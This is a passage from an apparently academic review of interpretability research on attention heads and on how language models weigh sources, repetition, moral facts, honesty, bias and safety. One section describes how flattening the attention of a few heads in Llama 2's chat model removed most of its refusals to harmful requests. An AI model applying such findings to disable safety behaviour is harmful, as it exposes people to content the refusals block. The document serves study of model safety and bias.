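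The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that matters at 99.8 per cent of tokens. This model uses rotary position embeddings, so the interaction between the two pieces depends on the distance between tokens, and it is strongest for recent ones. Without that dependence, two pieces that are almost always active should add roughly the same amount to every score and so cancel in the softmax, as μᵀWμ does. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that normally attend to them.

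Other pairs are more selective. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key piece for "it", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is unusual", but sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. But most of the attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one piece that is almost always active. So in this small model, much of what a head favours regardless of the query concerns position and layout. A larger model might favour more abstract things in this way, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

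Bushnaq and colleagues also show that a short explanation can seem complete when it isn't. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces switched on, the probability rises to 0.895. But when the researchers also switched on supposedly irrelevant pieces in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation that held up better under this test needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443. The output of the decomposition as a whole stays fairly close to the original model's when the search for damaging combinations is short, but becomes completely different when the search is longer.

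### What the decompositions miss

A large term in a decomposed score may explain only a small part of what the head does. *Progress on Attention* reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild whole attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. They couldn't reproduce the original patterns well with a manageable number of active pairs. Nearly all of their success came from about a thousand features that help the model repeat earlier text, and adding more features hardly helped. The rest of the pattern may depend on interactions that don't reduce to such pairs, and a modest preference for harm could easily be part of it.

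Heads also work together. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that the model completes by repeating the name "Aunt Sally". To prevent this, they had to interfere with 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to the name. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. A standing preference in one head may therefore have little effect if other heads offset it. If other heads share the preference, removing it from one head may change nothing.

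These methods explain scores, but attention weights depend on how each score compares with the others. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score. Suppose injury words have a standing term of 5, cost words have a standing term of 0, and the specific terms are equal. In a report with one word of each kind, the injury word gets 99.3 per cent of the weight, but if the report has no injury word, the cost word gets all of it. A head that ranks people strictly above money might behave this way. Luger and colleagues have so far examined only one pair of tokens at a time, and they say they could not have seen any logic of this kind.

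The names of the features can also be wrong. The model contains directions and numbers, and people (or another language model) add labels such as "correct answer" after looking at examples. A feature labelled "moral wrongdoing" might actually respond to the word "morally". A precise written rule would be easier to check, because researchers could apply it to new texts and count the exceptions. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce such rules. Lee and colleagues group it with the work of Kamath and colleagues because both start from the features of sparse autoencoders, so it leaves open whether those features are the right units.

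### Evaluative features

None of the experiments described here takes apart an attention score that depends on a moral property such as cruelty, fairness or the severity of a harm. The "correct answer" feature is evaluative only in that correctness is a standard. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they edited the part of their model involved in "emotion predictions", but the edit concerns emoticons and is in a feed-forward layer.

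Jermyn and colleagues come somewhat closer with a feature they call "valence". It tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its sign flips when the negation arrives. But they found it with a method that takes the model's attention patterns as given and learns what information moves along them. The feature therefore describes content that heads carry forward but doesn't explain why they attended to it.

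The standing term for words about harm would be comparatively easy to calculate. It requires an open model's query and key matrices and an average over many texts, but no dictionary of features. It would be harder to choose comparison words that match the harm words in frequency and usefulness, so that a difference in the standing term could count as evidence about harm.

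## Which sources and which moral facts models give weight to

If any of a model's attention scores responded to trustworthiness or harm, the effect should show in the model's output. Several studies from 2026 measured such effects, most using only outputs. An account of attention would have to explain the behaviour they found, though attention may not be its cause.

### Two tables that disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed language models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models answered a multiple-choice question about that detail. Because the subjects were fictional, no model could know the answer from training. Schuster and colleagues attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user such as "@GrantedMortal7505".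 Models can favour an option because of its position, so each of the 7,440 pairs appeared in both orders.

The measure of preference is the change that the sources make to the probability of an answer:

preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.70 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.50 removes any leaning towards A that is unrelated to the sources.

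All 13 open models, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, favoured claims with a source over claims without one. When both claims had a source, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media users. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.74. The ranking was nearly the same when the models could choose "Can't be answered", which would have been the sensible reply.

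### Repetition without credibility

This ranking looks like a judgment of credibility. Schuster and colleagues tested it against repetition, which makes a claim more salient but not more credible. They set one government table against a social media claim that either appeared twice or came from two users. The results table shows how far the average preference moved from its level with one table on each side.

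| Social media claim | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media claim in the first two settings and stayed with the government's in the third. They responded strongly when the same user posted the same table twice, which adds no evidence, but only weakly when a second user agreed, which adds at least some.

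Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when the model chose between government and social media, and it still preferred the government.

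Repetition doesn't affect every judgment in the same way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had models play a social media user scrolling through five news feeds, with one post repeated in each. The models then rated that post's claim and three new ones on scales from 1 to 7. The study measured the effect of repetition as the average difference between the ratings of repeated and new claims.

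| Model | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Qwen rated a claim's importance more than a point higher when the claim appeared five times in the prompt, although the claim itself hadn't changed. Asking a model how important something is may therefore measure how often it appeared in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings hardly changed, although it was among the models influenced by repetition in the experiment with tables. One possible reason is that the table experiment required a choice between competing answers, while the rating task didn't.

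### Sources with a reputation

Tests with invented sources show how models treat a type of source, but real sources also have reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. In direct tests, they asked a model which of two sources was better. In indirect tests, they showed it two items with the same meaning but different source labels and asked which item was better. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about half the time.

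Many preferences were far from 50 per cent, and they depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled *NEJM*, a leading medical journal, 96 per cent of the time when the papers were about health and medicine, but only 19 per cent of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 97 per cent of the time for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A fixed bonus for *NEJM* in a head's standing term couldn't produce this pattern by itself. The model has to combine the source with the topic somewhere, whether in the specific term, in the head's input hidden states or in later layers.

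Khan and colleagues also tested models on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet labels, the choices shifted with them, and models chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

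To test whether the models ranked outlets higher because their names appeared more often near words of praise, Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text. They counted how often each outlet appeared with "journalistic standards", a phrase used in their prompts. The counts did not explain the ranking. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This rules out one simple form of statistical salience, but the models could still have learned the ranking from what people write about these outlets in other words.

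Some of the preferences also depend on how a source is named. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its name but only 53 per cent under its social media handle, "@apfactcheck". Models' answers about sources are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the match between direct and indirect rankings varied widely. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's direct answer about credibility significantly contradicted its behaviour with the tables.

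### Noticing moral facts

A first test for moral facts is whether a model can still identify them when a prompt contains distractions. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then added material that should make no moral difference: an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else.

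To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues used a separate model that turns texts with similar meanings into vectors with similar directions. They matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the cosine similarities. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Under several kinds of distraction, a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored about as low as the unrelated lists, so the measure can detect failure.

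The measure might still miss a serious omission. Suppose a model lists five features of the scaffolding report, and after the distraction it slightly rewords four of them and leaves out the broken spine. If the four match at 0.90 and the closest match for the spine is 0.60, the average from the first list to the second is (4 × 0.90 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.84, which counts as stable. The number of listed features did change significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to rule out moral changes. They also note that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time.

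### Verdicts that move

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images with positive, neutral or negative emotional content. A negative story might describe a foul smell. They placed these distractors before moral questions and measured the probability of each verdict.

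The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B in easy cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Negative stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by more than 30 points on average compared with no story. But neutral and positive stories also lowered it in this model, so much of the drop came from having any story in the prompt. Compared with neutral stories, negative ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points in the models tested. In GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four main models, several of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling it to ignore irrelevant context didn't help consistently.

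Some facts should change a model's moral verdict, so a change isn't always a fault. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed each dilemma in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule. Models that usually kept to the rules shifted about as much as the others.

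The same changes also moved the judgments of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to personal relationships (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11) and least to explicit benefits (8), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits.

Of the three, the vivid descriptions are the most relevant to the question of value and salience. They were meant to make the suffering stand out more without changing the outcome. A shift in the verdict could mean that the model gives suffering the weight it deserves once the text makes it clear, or that it responds to words such as "screams". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the human responses don't settle which is right.

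### Stable lists, unstable verdicts

MORPH-1K and the distractor study seem to disagree, even though Kilov and colleagues reused the short stories that Shaw and colleagues had selected. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Shaw and colleagues mainly tested models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, while Kilov and colleagues tested much larger ones and let them reason at length. But both results could hold for the same model, because its list shows which facts it picks out, while its verdict also depends on how much weight it gives each one.

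A simple model of a verdict adds up the considerations:

log-odds of helping = Σ_k w_k x_k

Here x_k is 1 if consideration k is present and 0 if it isn't, and w_k is its weight in the decision (not an attention weight), which is negative if it counts against helping. Suppose a cyclist is lying hurt in the road and stopping would make you late for work. If the injury has a weight of 2 and the delay a weight of −1, the log-odds of helping are 1, a probability of 73 per cent. After a story about a foul smell, the weights might become 1.6 and −1.4, which would lower the log-odds to 0.2 and the probability to 55 per cent. A list of relevant features would include the injury and the delay in both cases, so it wouldn't show this change.

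The change in probability also depends on how confident the model already was. If the injury had started with a weight of 5, the same two changes would have lowered the probability only from 98 to 96 per cent. A strong model's verdicts may therefore stay steady while its weighting shifts, so log-odds are a better measure than probabilities.

The difference between lists and verdicts resembles the difference between knowing about a burden and finding it salient in Blum's subway example. MORPH-1K tests something closer to knowing. To find out whether lists and verdicts actually diverge, researchers would have to ask the same model for both, with the same distractor and the same amount of reasoning.

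### From behaviour back to attention

It is tempting to conclude that a model that sides with the government pays more attention to the government's table. But the same preference could arise in at least three places. Suppose a single head reads the two conflicting claims, with attention weights a_G for the government's and a_U for the social media user's. Let u_G and u_U be how strongly the copied content of each claim supports its own answer, per unit of weight, and let c be anything that later layers add because they detect an official source. Then

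log-odds of the government's answer = a_G u_G − a_U u_U + c.

| Where the preference arises | a_G | a_U | u_G | u_U | c | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the head looks | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| What it copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later layers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In each case the model chooses the government's answer 73 per cent of the time. The attention weights favour the government only in the first case, so we can't tell from the output which case we are in.

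Under the same formula, a repeated claim could win without any judgment. If the social media table appears twice and all three tables get the same attention score, the softmax gives each a third of the weight, so the repeated claim gets two thirds. With u_G = u_U = 2 and c = 0, the repeated claim wins 66 per cent of the time. The government's table would need an attention score higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to draw level. This explanation would also fit the small effect of naming two users above a single table, which adds a source but doesn't repeat the claim. It is only a guess, because Schuster and colleagues measured outputs rather than attention weights.

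Khan, Bouleimen, Kilov, Shaw and their colleagues also worked from outputs alone, but Sauter and Schirmer looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted its hidden state at the end of each original dilemma from its hidden state at the end of the changed version, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases where the verdict moved more. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states in a single layer between layers 14 and 22 increased the model's response to the changes in the dilemmas, and subtracting it reduced or reversed that response. The direction therefore affects the verdict, but changing a hidden state can alter the queries of later heads, the content they copy and what the feed-forward layers compute, and the experiment doesn't show which of these effects changed the verdict.

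*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examines a source preference most closely. Liao and Cao showed image-reading models screenshots of news articles and asked whether the source was credible and trustworthy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, poorly sourced articles under a respected outlet's name had average log-odds of 1.58 for "Yes" (equivalent to a probability of 83 per cent), while well-sourced articles under a tabloid's name had −1.00 (27 per cent). When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model gave answers that depended on the text and almost not at all on the outlet, so it could detect the difference in sourcing.

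They then copied the hidden state at the last token from one screenshot's run into another's. In the early and middle layers, this made almost no difference. From layer 19 of 28, the copied state began to carry over the credibility of the first screenshot's outlet. Since only attention moves information between positions, heads around this depth probably bring either the outlet's reputation or a finished assessment to the last token.

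An article's sourcing quality took effect at the same depth as its outlet. Copying the last token's hidden state in layers 19 to 21 transferred 76 per cent of the difference between outlets and 75 per cent of the difference between good and poor sourcing. Liao and Cao conclude that both kinds of information use the same pathway and that the outlet usually outweighs sourcing quality because its signal is larger. In the formula above, though, a larger signal could come from a larger a or a larger u, and Liao and Cao did not separate the contributions of individual heads.

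An experiment on the conflicting tables could separate them. Researchers could swap the two source labels, matched in length so that the tokens line up, and run the model on the new prompt while holding every head's attention weights at their values from the original prompt. If the preference still follows the government label to the other table, it doesn't depend on a change in attention weights. If the preference disappears, the attention weights were necessary for it, and researchers could then look for the heads responsible, as some have tried to do for moral verdicts.

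## Attention heads reported to carry safety, bias and other values

Several research groups have searched models for attention heads involved in harmlessness, honesty or social stereotypes, and most report finding some. They usually identify these heads by their outputs, which depend on both the attention weights and the content the heads copy. A head could therefore be vital to honest answers even if its attention weights are the same for an honest text and a dishonest one. Only experiments that measure or change the attention weights can show whether a value affects which content a head selects.

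### Probes for honesty and verbosity

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for "value heads" in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The values they studied were harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

They gave the model a question together with a finished answer and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head and dimension, they then trained a probe to separate answers that had the property from answers that lacked it. For honesty, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe learns a single direction θ and turns a head's output x into a probability:

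p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Ma and colleagues ranked attention heads by their probes' accuracy on new examples. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 per cent of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.8 for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence.

To test whether the model uses the highest-ranked heads, they ablated the top 15 per cent for each dimension by shrinking the heads' value vectors almost to zero. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same way. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that another language model judged to have the property.

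| Dimension | Original model | Random heads ablated | Value heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (TruthfulQA) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness (JailbreakBench) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Removing 15 per cent of the model's heads at random already lowered its honesty by 20 points, so only the further drop from 0.41 to 0.14 is evidence about the value heads in particular. That drop is unlikely to be chance, since honesty averaged 0.40 over five random selections, with a standard deviation of 0.08. In all six models, ablating the value heads reduced honesty, helpfulness and coherence significantly more than random ablation did. The results for harmlessness were less consistent. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, was about as harmless without its harmlessness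 heads (0.37) as without random ones (0.35).

The heads therefore contribute to honest answers, but perhaps because they contribute to good answers of any kind. Each set contains 15 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, or about 154. The harmlessness and honesty sets share 95 heads, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 23. Ma and colleagues found that ablating a dimension's own heads usually reduced it more than ablating another dimension's heads, so the sets are not interchangeable. But a model that has become incoherent is unlikely to do well on honesty or helpfulness either.

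They tried to rule out general damage by measuring how well the ablated models predicted ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-8B had an error measure of 10.14 whether it was intact, missing the value heads or missing random heads. The figures for the other three models didn't change either. It seems unlikely that removing random heads would leave every figure unchanged to two decimal places, so the ablation may not have taken effect in this check.

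The set of value heads also depends on how researchers label the answers. For coherence, Ma and colleagues counted a rating of 4 out of 4 as coherent and ratings of 0 or 1 as incoherent. When they counted only ratings of 0 as incoherent, the ranking of the heads changed almost completely. Ablating the first set of top heads lowered coherence from 0.79 to 0.22, while ablating the new set raised it slightly to 0.85.

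None of this evidence concerns the query-key part of the heads. The ablation leaves the attention weights of the first affected heads unchanged and removes those heads' output. Attention weights in later layers can change, but only because the input to those layers has changed. The probes classify finished answers, so they don't show that a head gave more weight to one part of the input than to another. To test that, researchers could put a true and a false statement in the same prompt and compare the attention weights on the two.

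The term "value head" also covers properties that are not values in the usual sense, such as verbosity, which is included because the dataset has ratings for it. The same method would find heads for any property with enough labelled examples. Ma and colleagues describe their choice of dimensions as mainly heuristic and accept that their experiments do not fully establish causality. They also raised the honesty score of Yi-1.5-9B from 0.62 to 0.69 by pushing the outputs of its honesty heads in the direction typical of true answers. This is further evidence that the heads' outputs matter, but it doesn't concern which tokens the heads attend to.

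### When a probe succeeds and ablation does little

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what information a model uses. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained probes on head outputs to distinguish stereotypical sentences from sentences that contradict the stereotype. The probes were right 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80 per cent for a small Llama 3.2 model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

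D'Souza then found the individual numbers in the head outputs that the probes relied on most. Setting about 400 of them to zero reduced the GPT-2 probe's accuracy to chance, but hardly changed how often the models assigned the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. That share, which would be 50 per cent for a model with no preference, fell from 55.97 to 55.85 per cent in GPT-2 and from 58.2 to 57.7 per cent in Llama.

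A probe on GPT-2's initial word vectors, before any attention head had acted on them, was also right 73 per cent of the time. The probes on the heads may therefore have detected information that was already in those vectors. D'Souza suggests that the stereotype signal is spread over many components and can bypass any small group of them.

This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, who removed far more of each model and saw large effects.

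### Four heads in an image model

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used a stricter comparison with random heads. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to assign one of 42 occupations to each of 25,416 photographs of people. The model labelled 78 per cent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 per cent of male doctors.

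For each head, Yasser and colleagues averaged the output over all photographs of one occupation and compared the average's direction with CLIP's representations of phrases such as "female person" and "physician". Four of the model's 384 heads stood out for gender. They replaced each of these heads' outputs with its average over all photographs, which removes whatever the head contributes about a particular image. They did the same with ten random draws of four heads from the same layers.

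They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender among people with the same true occupation, and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible.

| | Cramér's V for gender | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Four selected heads ablated | 0.362 | 64.72% |
| Four random heads ablated (average) | 0.381 | 64.16% |

Taking the random heads from the same layers matters because later layers affect the output more directly. V had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the random sets, so the selected heads clearly had an effect that random ones don't, though most of the bias remained.

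The effect was much larger for doctors. Ablating the four heads reduced the share of female doctors labelled as nurses from 78 to 55 per cent and raised the share labelled correctly from 13 to 30 per cent. One head in the last layer accounted for most of this change. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, and Yasser and colleagues warn that the ablation redistributes bias and doesn't produce a neutral model.

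The selection was partly circular, as they acknowledge. They tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one whose heads reduced V the most without lowering accuracy. The heads were therefore selected using the same measure that later tested them, while the random sets were not. This probably doesn't explain all of a reduction of more than nine standard deviations, but the true effect could be smaller than the one in the table. The same method worked much less well for age, where ablating three heads changed V only from 0.224 to 0.222.

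As with the value heads, the evidence about these four heads comes from their outputs. One of them might give more attention weight to a person's hair than to the stethoscope, or it might weight both equally and copy mainly the information that indicates gender. Replacing the head's output with an average removes the effect in either case, so this test can't distinguish between the two.

### Two ways to switch off a head

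Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, came closer to separating these possibilities. To find which heads help a chat model refuse harmful requests, they disabled heads in two ways. Flattening gives every available token practically the same attention weight, but the head still copies content as before. Shrinking keeps the weights unchanged but makes the copied content so small that the head adds almost nothing.

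The made-up head that processed "her" in "Lawyer loses her case" illustrates the difference. Its value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Treatment | Weight on "Lawyer" | Weight on "loses" | Weight on "her" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.76, 0.33) |
| Flattening | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Shrinking to a thousandth | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.0008, 0.0003) |

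After flattening, the output is about as long as before but no longer comes mainly from "Lawyer". After shrinking, hardly any output is left.

Flattening a few heads in Llama 2's chat model made the model answer most of the harmful requests in the tests. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads for their effect over a whole set of requests, flattening raised the share answered by 63 to 68 percentage points, depending on the set, and shrinking raised it by no more than 2. When they chose heads separately for each request, flattening raised the share by 46 to 50 points and shrinking raised it by 22 to 30. Flattening did little damage to the model's performance on ordinary tasks, so the rise wasn't simply a result of general damage to the model.

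Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads support safety by extracting crucial information from the prompt, which would place their role in the query-key part. The weak effect of shrinking is a problem for this conclusion, because if refusals depended on the information a head extracted, removing the head's output should also have reduced refusals.

They suggest that the rest of the model can compensate for a missing head. But then it should also be able to compensate for a head with flat weights, unless the flattened output itself causes harm. It could, because a head that normally gives almost all its weight to an attention sink may add almost nothing to the hidden state. Shrinking such a head changes little, while flattening makes it add an average of the entire prompt. The two tests also picked out largely different heads, so their figures may not show how the same heads respond to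 each treatment.

The flattening result shows that refusals can depend on the attention weights of a few heads. To show that those heads were giving extra weight to signs of harm, Zhou and colleagues would also have needed to measure which words the heads attended to in harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise alike.

A later experiment suggests that the output-value part matters more when refusals are steered. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), researchers changed a model's tendency to refuse by adding a fixed direction to its hidden states. Holding the attention weights at their normal values made little difference to the effect, but holding the value vectors at theirs removed much of it. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because the added direction may work through different components from those that normally lead to a refusal.

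To examine where the safety heads come from, Zhou and colleagues also replaced only the chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, from before safety training. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the chat model. Vicuna, another chat model built on the same base, shared many of the first chat model's safety heads. If some heads do respond to harmful content, they probably learned to do so in pretraining. The small change in attention that Chen and colleagues measured after HIPO training is consistent with this.

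In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusals less dependent on a few heads by randomly switching off head outputs during training.

### From "emotional" to "women"

In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) directly measured whether attention weights follow a stereotype. They studied GPT-2 and BERT, an older model in which each token can attend to words on both sides of it.

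They began with outputs. A standard test, whose result we can call S, measures how much closer stereotyped words such as "emotional" are to words for one sex than to words for the other in the model's final layer. Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how quickly the size of S changes with m:

b = ∂|S| / ∂m

If b is positive, slightly reducing the head's output would reduce the measured bias, and Yang and colleagues call the head biased. So far, the method has the same limitation as the others, because it identifies heads by what they contribute.

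Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' attention weights on minimal pairs. One sentence, from a Reddit forum, describes women as "more emotional beings". In one of BERT's biased heads, the rescaled weight from "emotional" to "women" was 0.0167. When they replaced "women" with "men", the weight from "emotional" to "men" was 0.0073. In a regular head, the weight hardly changed.

They repeated this with 500 sentences that contained stereotypes about women or men, and again with stereotypes about Black and white people. For each set of heads, they tested whether the average weight on the group word was higher in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. The table gives the t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error. In this test, a value above about 1.65 is statistically significant.

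| Model and stereotype | Biased heads | Regular heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 3.18 | −1.48 |
| GPT-2, gender | 2.90 | 0.21 |
| BERT, race | 2.32 | −0.11 |

The biased heads gave significantly more weight to the stereotyped group in all three cases, while the regular heads did so in none. The biased heads' average differences were small, though, at 0.14, 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations (each t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of sentences). In many individual sentences, the difference must have been close to zero or in the opposite direction.

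This is evidence about the query-key part, because replacing one word in the sentence changes the share of attention that the word in that position receives. The head's scores therefore depend on the combination of "emotional" and "women", not just on whether a word refers to people.

This difference doesn't show that the head judges women to be emotional, or that it judges anything. A stereotype is also a pattern in which words people write together. If "emotional" occurs more often near "women" than near "men" in the training text, connecting the two could help with prediction, and the head would show the same difference without any evaluation. The swapped sentences may also be less natural, since people wrote the originals about the other group.

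Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in attention contributes to the model's bias. They selected heads by the effect of their outputs and then observed the attention weights, but they never changed the weights while keeping the copied content fixed. Selecting heads by their outputs also has risks. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) audits another method for finding biased heads and concludes that the method doesn't establish that the bias is located in those heads.

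*What Drives Representation Steering?* tested the query-key part without singling out particular heads, and found that it mattered little. Among the results about particular heads, only the flattening test by Zhou and colleagues and the comparison of sentence pairs by Yang and colleagues concern the query-key part directly. Zhou and colleagues changed the attention weights but did not show what the heads had been attending to. Yang and colleagues found that attention differed between the paired sentences, but they did not alter it. An experiment could both show and change what a biased head attends to by giving it the attention weights from the "men" sentence while the model processes the "women" sentence, with everything else unchanged. If the measured bias fell, the head's attention weights would be part of its cause.

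## Telling a value from the words and patterns that accompany it

Even if an experiment showed that a head's attention weights help cause a model's bias, we still wouldn't know whether the head responds to the stereotype or just to words that often appear together. The same question applies to every head that researchers have linked to a value. Two audits from 2026 address it, one for moral judgment and one for social bias.

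### Three readings of a "moral" head

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". Some attention heads clearly affect this answer, but a head could be responding to the moral subject matter, the need to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally", and each explanation makes a different prediction. A head that responds to judgments of conduct need not have any special connection to morality, because people also judge conduct as unwise, rude, clumsy or badly reasoned. The paper calls all such judgments normative.

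| What the head responds to | Role when the prompt contains "morally" | Role when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger in moral judgments than in others | Larger in moral judgments than in others |
| Any normative judgment | Equal in moral and other normative judgments, smaller in descriptions | Equal in moral and other normative judgments, smaller in descriptions |
| The word "morally" | Equal whatever the prompt is about | Hardly any |

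To test these predictions, Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, in which one version is better than the other by some standard. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. The other normative pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. In a descriptive pair, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, nobody does anything right or wrong.

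Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which the annotators largely agreed with the intended category: 80 moral, 107 other normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative pairs.

They tested the phrases on 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt started with two fixed sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad. The phrase came next, followed by "is morally" in one prompt and just "is" in another. A model's score for a phrase is the total probability it assigns to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative ones. For each pair, the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one measures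 how strongly the model favours the better version.

### Why raw effects mislead

Liga and colleagues measured a head's effect by patching. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and recorded how much the score changed. They first did this with 73 earlier moral pairs and 32 descriptive control pairs. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. If that difference were enough to identify a moral head, most of the model's heads would be moral heads.

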